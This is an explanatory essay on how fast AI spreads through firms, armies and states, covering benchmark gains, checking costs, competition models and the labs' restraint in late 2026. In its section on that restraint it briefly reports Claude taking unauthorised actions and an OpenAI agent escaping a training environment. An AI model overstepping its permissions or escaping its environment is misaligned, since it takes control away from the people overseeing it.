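The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents can finish paid freelance projects to a professional standard. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and took people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

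The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%, so the top score had risen more than sixteenfold. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most office and coding work, reached about 21%.

Fable 5.2 still fails on 58.7% of the projects, and the client doesn't know beforehand which ones. Somebody has to examine every result and redo the failures. If checking a project takes a share $c$ of the time that doing it would take, and the AI succeeds on a share $p$, the client saves

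$$p - c$$

of the original working time. With checking at 10%, a success rate of 41.3% saves about 31% of the hours. At 2.5%, the client would have lost 7.5%. So over that year AI went from being a waste of time on such projects to being worth a try, provided the work is easy to check. If checking takes 40% of the time, as it might for a structural drawing that has to be safe, there is still almost nothing to gain.

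The formula gives no value to a failed attempt, although a person can often repair one. Clients can also learn which kinds of project the AI handles well and give it only those. Both make AI more useful than the score suggests. But each project on the index comes with a written brief and all the necessary files. The wholesaler would have to prepare these itself, which is much of the work of putting AI to use.

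### An AI that starts like a new employee

The strongest objection to all this is that a sufficiently capable AI could adapt to the firm, so the firm wouldn't have to adapt to it. The wholesaler can hire a clerk without an integration project. The clerk gets a login, reads some old complaints and asks colleagues about anything unclear. An AI that can use ordinary software could do the same, and could read five years of complaints in an afternoon. It would learn from them that regular customers get a week to report damage. It could then write its own connecting code, draft the test cases and suggest other jobs it might do. Anything one copy learned about the firm's habits would be available to every other copy.

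The AI Futures Project compares using a language model to a lawyer consulting a paralegal, or a politician consulting an assistant. It argues that fitting AI into existing work should be almost trivial, because law firms did not have to reorganise to use paralegals' advice.

Its main evidence is that professionals started using AI without waiting for their institutions. Besides the study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, it cites a 2024 survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62% already used AI to help write code and another 14% planned to start soon. Scott Alexander and many of his fellow doctors use language models to check their treatment plans. Many people use AI at work against company policy.

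The lawyers' figure is probably too high. It comes from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, while the American Bar Association's survey for the same year found about 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions, so a doctor who uses AI may only be using it to type up dictated notes. But even the lower figures show that individuals can adopt AI without going through procurement. Official surveys can miss this use. The British interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology at each firm, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges that its survey doesn't capture use that managers don't know about.

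The comparison with a new employee also has limits. New clerks take months to become fully useful, partly because they learn some lessons from events, such as a freeze that bursts pipes across the county. Employers know roughly which mistakes people make, and they give a clerk more authority as trust grows. A thousand copies of one model have the same faults, so a firm has reason to give them authority more slowly. A new clerk also fills an existing job, whereas most of the gain from AI would come from changing the jobs.

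AI companies have not relied on their own models to integrate AI into customers' work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sent its engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as advice about pesticides. That was in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the events of 2026 are a better test of whether models can do this work.

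### Rewrites and stalled projects

Software rewrites are the most impressive evidence that AI can do its own integration. Claude converted Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs other programs, into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising (Jarred Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, July 2026). The code-hosting company GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of this work, with a team in support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

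Companies used to avoid replacing old software because rewriting a large working program was slow and often failed. Old software is also a common reason firms can't connect their data. If AI can replace it in weeks, a delay that lasted years at many companies could mostly disappear.

But a rewrite is unusually well suited to AI. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and automatic tests can compare the two. Nearly all the necessary knowledge is in the code. Mistakes along the way needn't harm customers, because the old version keeps running until the new one is ready. Very few people have to agree to the rewrite, and nobody's job changes when it is finished. Handling the wholesaler's complaints has none of these advantages. Bun also belongs to Anthropic, so its engineer had unusually good access to the model and to advice about it.

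Stalled projects are harder to study because companies rarely announce them. The best-known figures come from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by a research group at MIT. About 60% of the organisations in its sample had looked into AI systems built for business, 20% had piloted one, and only 5% had put one into regular use. The sample was small, and the study counted projects that had not succeeded within months as unsuccessful, so the 5% reflects how early adoption was more than how often projects fail.

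Figures from 2026 show the same pattern less dramatically. In McKinsey's survey, smaller organisations were no more likely to be scaling up agents than a year earlier, although the agents had become far more capable. The Office for National Statistics found that the share of British businesses using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, while the number of AI technologies used per business rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. This measure is crude, because a firm that moves from writing advertisements with a language model to running its whole complaints department on one still counts as using one technology. But two other figures cited by The Next Web also fit the pattern. Only 4% of British firms using AI said it had reduced their headcount, and 7% of organisations had an enterprise-wide AI strategy.

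The smaller firms in McKinsey's survey have not yet started to make progress, which suggests that better models do not remove the organisational obstacles by themselves. These firms may still progress, because models can improve for a long time before they can do a job unsupervised. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were nearly useless as recently as the autumn of 2025, and most firms have had only weeks with models that finish two projects in five. The rewrites show that the technical part of integration has become much faster, but the surveys give little sign that the rest has.

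### Five clerks with a free day each

Individual use of AI changes an organisation only under certain conditions. Suppose the wholesaler has five complaints clerks, and each secretly uses a chatbot that saves a fifth of the working week. Together they save 40 hours a week, equivalent to one full-time job. But the firm gains nothing until somebody combines the clerks' five spare days, for example by moving one clerk to sales. The manager can't do that without knowing about the saved time, which the clerks have good reason to hide. The customer also still waits three days for the manager's signature.

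*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, found productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled experiments, 15–30% in experiments at real workplaces, and generally less in studies that only observed what happened after AI arrived. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which explains part of the difference. The review also found that ordinary companies often barely changed how they were organised, even when individuals became more productive. But open-source software developers, who can largely choose their own work, spent more time writing code and less time managing projects.

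The gap between what AI does for a person and what it does for their organisation is smallest when the organisation is only one or a few people. A lawyer who practises alone can use a saved day to take on another client that week without asking permission. In the British survey's first wave, an average of 38% of staff used AI at adopting firms with five to nine employees, compared with 20% at large ones. Yotzov and colleagues also find more AI use at younger firms, which have fewer old procedures to undo, though young firms are also more common in industries such as software.

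Unofficial use can still make it easier for a large organisation to adopt AI later. By the time the wholesaler's managers consider AI, the clerks may already know which complaints it handles well, which saves much of the time spent looking for uses and some of the time spent on checking. Managers benefit only if the clerks are willing to tell them, so a firm that promises not to cut the clerks' jobs may learn more than one that bans chatbots. However good the chatbot becomes, the clerks cannot remove the requirement for a manager's signature, and a competitor that never had that requirement would have a head start.

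## Whether competition speeds deployment

A firm that waits before using AI often saves money, because the technology gets cheaper and other firms make the early mistakes. But the firm may lose customers to a rival that didn't wait. Competition speeds up deployment when the likely loss is larger than the saving.

### Two wholesalers

Suppose two rival wholesalers, A and B, each earn £10 million a year. Adopting AI now instead of later costs a firm £3 million in higher prices and disruption. If only one of them adopts, its faster service takes £5 million of profit from the other. The table gives A's profit first and B's second, in millions of pounds.

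| | B waits | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A adopts** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

A and B each earn £2 million more by adopting, whatever the other does. So both adopt and earn £7 million each, although each would have earned £10 million if both had waited. Their customers get faster service, but neither firm has won any business from the other.

If a lone adopter could take only £2 million from its rival, it would earn £9 million instead of £10 million, so neither firm would want to go first. A firm whose rival had already adopted would earn £8 million by waiting and £7 million by following, so both firms would wait. Competition therefore speeds adoption only when the business at stake exceeds the saving from waiting.

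A firm's incentive to adopt early also depends on how long it would need to catch up later. If B could copy A within three months just by buying the same model, it would lose only about £1.25 million, and might sensibly wait to see how A got on. If B needed two or three years to reorganise, it would lose £10 million to £15 million. Slow reorganisation delays the benefits of AI but also gives firms in competitive industries a reason to start early.

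Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a different way for competition to cause more automation than firms would jointly choose. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the industry. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving in wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales. In the model, each firm automates this share of its jobs:

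$$\text{share automated} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

Here $s$ is the saving per job, $\ell$ is the industry's lost sales per job, $N$ is the number of firms, and $k$ measures how quickly further jobs get harder to automate. In one of the paper's examples, AI does a job for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and people who lose their jobs recover 30% of the lost income. As fractions of the wage, $s$ is then 0.7 and $\ell$ is 0.35. The table uses $k = 1$.

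| Firms in the industry | Share of jobs each firm automates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 66.5% |
| Very many | 70% |

The firms would earn the most in total at 35% automation, however many firms there are. Discussing it wouldn't keep them at that level, because each firm gains by automating more, whatever the others do.

The size of the effect depends on the assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which is far too high for most industries. If they spent 2%, firms would jointly prefer to automate 68.6%, and even a very large number of competitors would automate only 70%. The model makes more sense for a whole economy than for a single industry. It also doesn't cover how soon firms automate, only how much.

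### The boldest adopters

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect the boldest adopters to set the pace, and they think sceptics look only at the most conservative ones. In one of their examples, from July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI briefly took it down, and after it came back, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. A hospital would probably have permanently dropped software that failed like that.

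In the wholesaler example, however, a bold firm never changes its rival's decision. With £2 million at stake, A might adopt out of enthusiasm, but B would still do better to wait. With £5 million at stake, B would adopt regardless of what A did. A bold firm matters in practice because its experience helps reveal these figures, which real firms don't know.

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If Block keeps its customers, its competitors will have good evidence that similar cuts can work, but if its service gets worse, its example may slow adoption.

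### What competition did to earlier technologies

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes firms more innovative. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow made the classic case that it does. A monopolist that already earns 8, and would earn 10 with a new process, gains only 2 from it. A newcomer that earns nothing, and would take over the market with the same process, gains 10. The monopolist has less reason to innovate because it would mostly be replacing its own profits. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery answered in 1982 that if a newcomer might get the process first, the monopolist also stands to lose the 8, so it has good reason to hurry.

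The newcomer in Arrow's analysis owns the invention, but every wholesaler can buy the same AI model on the same day. So an AI adopter's advantage has to come from how it uses the model, for example by reorganising faster than its rivals.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, showed how competition can both encourage and discourage innovation. Suppose a firm ahead of its rival earns 10, a firm behind earns nothing, and two level firms earn 5 each under mild competition but only 1 each under fierce competition. Fiercer competition then encourages level firms to innovate, because pulling ahead raises their earnings by 9 rather than 5, but discourages firms that are behind, because catching up raises theirs by only 1 rather than 5.

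Innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, in an inverted U, because more industries end up with a leader and laggards. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in British firms' American patents, and it has shaped much of the later research. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, by Griffith and Van Reenen, reviews that research. But in 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a slightly negative relationship in American data. Patents also measure invention rather than the adoption of existing technology, such as a wholesaler buying an AI model.

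Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016) studied how growing Chinese imports affected technology adoption by firms in twelve European countries. Firms that faced more of this competition increased their use of computers, and employment shifted towards the more technologically advanced firms. Together, the two effects accounted for about 14% of Europe's technology upgrading between 2000 and 2007. Other economists later disputed the study's results on patents, but even taken at face value, the study suggests that one of the strongest competitive shocks in decades explained only a small part of the upgrading.

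Competition can also spread a technology by replacing the firms that don't use it. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C.J. Krizan found that nearly all productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s came from new, more productive shops displacing less productive ones. But many unproductive businesses survive for years. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top in productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom.

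Suppose an AI-based firm starts with 5% of its market. If the ratio of its sales to its competitors' grows 20% a year, it needs about 16 years to reach half the market, and if that ratio doubles every year, it needs just over four. Software companies sometimes grow that fast, but a wholesaler would have to add warehouses and lorries to do so.

The early adopters of AI may be established firms rather than newcomers. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), an analysis of business use of ChatGPT, larger firms and those that rely more on assets such as software and know-how tend to adopt earlier. If these firms are also better at fitting AI into their work, the gap between them and smaller firms could widen. Small firms would then be the laggards in the inverted U, and more competition might discourage them from adopting AI.

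### Where customers can't leave

In some sectors, an organization that adopts AI late loses very little business. A patient with chest pain goes to the nearest emergency department whether or not it uses AI. Most children attend a school near home, so a school that uses AI well can't draw much funding away from neighbouring schools. People can't file their tax returns with another country's tax office if their own is slow.

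Utilities usually have no local competitor, and many have little to gain from lower costs because a regulator sets their prices to cover costs and a return on their equipment. If AI saves such a company £5 million in wages, the regulator may pass most of that on to customers at the next price review.

Government, including state schools, employs about 15% of American workers, and private health care employs roughly another 10%. If these sectors automate more slowly than others, Baumol's cost disease will increase their share of spending.

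Organizations that face little competition can still adopt AI. The AI Futures Project cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. A civil servant doesn't need pressure from a competitor to draft a letter with a chatbot. Redesigning a whole department is harder to start without that pressure, though a budget cut might have the same effect. Competition also varies among hospitals, and researchers found that English public hospitals with more rivals nearby were better managed.

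### Armies and great powers

Governments face a different kind of competition, over security. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a new military technology depends on the money and organisational change it requires, and that such change is harder for organisations that are old, experiment little, or define their purpose narrowly.

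A threat from a rival gives a government a reason to adopt a new technology, but doesn't supply the money or change the organisation. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organisational change, so few navies ever adopted them on a large scale. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older militant groups with settled methods, such as the IRA, didn't take it up.

Commercial AI is cheap by military standards, at least for office work. Under Horowitz's theory, many armies should therefore try it, but far fewer should reorganise around it. The American evidence fits so far. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The military's chatbot service, which opened to about three million people in December 2025, had more than a million users roughly two months later. Adoption has been very fast, but a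 million people can use a chatbot without any change to the chain of command.

Spending gives a similar impression. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies in July 2025, more than a year earlier than the AI Futures Project had expected in its scenario. But the sum was less than a thousandth of the annual defence budget. The Pentagon later shut out one of the four, Anthropic, over the terms of use, so rivalry with China didn't stop the government from giving up a leading supplier.

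War creates much stronger pressure to deploy than peacetime rivalry does. In Ukraine, drone makers can learn within days whether a change works, and they often have to revise their designs again within weeks. An army at peace can't tell whether its rival's AI is any good, so it may adopt AI early out of fear or put off an unpopular reorganisation for years.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, studies economic power over a longer period in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through many industries, regardless of who invented it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became more productive by spreading machine-made, interchangeable parts through its industries. Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but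 the United States spread computers more widely. Ding gives much of the credit to education that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

By this theory, a short lead in the best model matters less than the number of hospitals and factories that can use a good one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while electricity took decades to spread through factories. In August 2025, China's State Council called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets may encourage shallow use, since a phone with an AI assistant may count even if its owner never uses the assistant.

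Ding's theory is based on a few countries and on technologies that didn't improve themselves. If AI automated AI research, a lead of a few months could grow and become decisive, as the AI Futures Project expects. Ding's view seems more useful for ordinary industries, where most of the delay comes after invention.

Rivalry between states could also favour use over research. *AI 2027* describes a race in which the United States devotes its chips mainly to building better models. Leicht doubts a government would do this, because a model good enough to justify such a race would also be good enough to make the army more effective. A government that kept its chips for research would risk facing a rival that had put a slightly worse model to work everywhere.

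### How laboratories race, and what they can sell

AI companies sell similar products, and the leading American ones are usually only a few months apart. A company that holds a new model back for six weeks may therefore give up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months on testing and other preparations before releasing it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate new models, and that people involved blamed competition.

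Faster release lets other firms start using a model sooner, but they may not be ready. A wholesaler that needs two years to reorganise gains little from getting a model six weeks earlier. A developer that rushes its testing may also release a model that customers trust less.

A shortage of chips limits what the winner of such a race can sell. Suppose one AI company has a better model and half of its competitor's customers want to switch, but it has spare chips for only a tenth of them. The competitor then keeps most of its business and has less reason to rush. In the wholesaler example, the amount at stake falls from £5 million towards £2 million.

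Chips that are serving customers can't train the next model. Leicht argues that this trade-off gets worse as AI improves. If agents could work for twice as long and people used them twice as much, they would need four times the compute, and a threefold gain in efficiency wouldn't be enough to offset that. Companies can't stop serving customers, because they would lose their investors. Serving millions of people also takes marketing, legal and support staff, and Leicht thinks this makes a research company slower to innovate.

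### The restraint of late 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the mechanism would work only if the leading companies took part and could show they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the proposal was genuine. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai inferred that both the United States and China would have to join.

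Both leading companies soon slowed down on their own. Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to a 1 September report (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from a training environment. The company said this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

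Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of one-off decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He warned that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so the two wholesalers would face the same problem if they agreed to wait.

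On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It might wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards can keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

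OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still credits commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), the proposed measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which the company's chief scientist had suggested a week earlier. Constantin notes that the founders didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

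Forecasters expect Anthropic's training delay to have very little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Later models still benefit from research done during the delay. Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

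| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automated AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all office work about 4 weeks | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait (60 for Gould and Bostock) | Automated AI research about 2 months later, nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months | Superintelligence 126 days later |

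Both estimates come from one group's model, so they are not independent. The model also assumes that AI will speed up its own development, which makes any fixed wait matter more than it would if progress were slower. Even so, the longest wait in the table delays the automation of office work by less than half a year, compared with the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in his September essay.

It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips to refine the results. If so, it might lose little by waiting. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to lose the company much business.

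Companies may therefore be able to show some restraint even in a race. Buyers may value a careful supplier, and a rival that is short of chips can't take many of its customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that competition can spread good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic also makes others race, and that it could set an example from second place.

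Longer restraint would be harder to keep up. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). A company would also need to know whether its competitors were really slowing down. Sarma and colleagues point out that competitive pressure discourages each company from sharing the figures others would most want to see, on how much of its research AI does.

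### Limits that competition can and can't remove

Competition speeds deployment most when the obstacle is reluctance. A manager who insists on signing every refund may stop once customers start leaving for a firm that pays the same day. Competition can also change some rules. A state that loses companies to a more permissive neighbour may relax its regulations, and a defence ministry that fears falling behind can waive its internal procedures. Rules with strong public support are much harder to change. Few voters would accept less testing of medicines just because another country approved them faster.

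When a scarce input limits deployment, competition mostly raises the price of that input. If two AI companies want the same 100,000 chips, the higher bidder gets them, but there are still only 100,000. The high price encourages chipmakers to build more factories, which take years to complete. Electricity is similar, except that a company can sometimes pay for its own generators.

Skilled people take longer still to train. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Most of them already worked for competitors, so the offers did much more to move researchers between companies than to increase their number. A hospital that wants someone who understands both its wards and its software has to bid against companies like Meta or spend years training a nurse to do the job.
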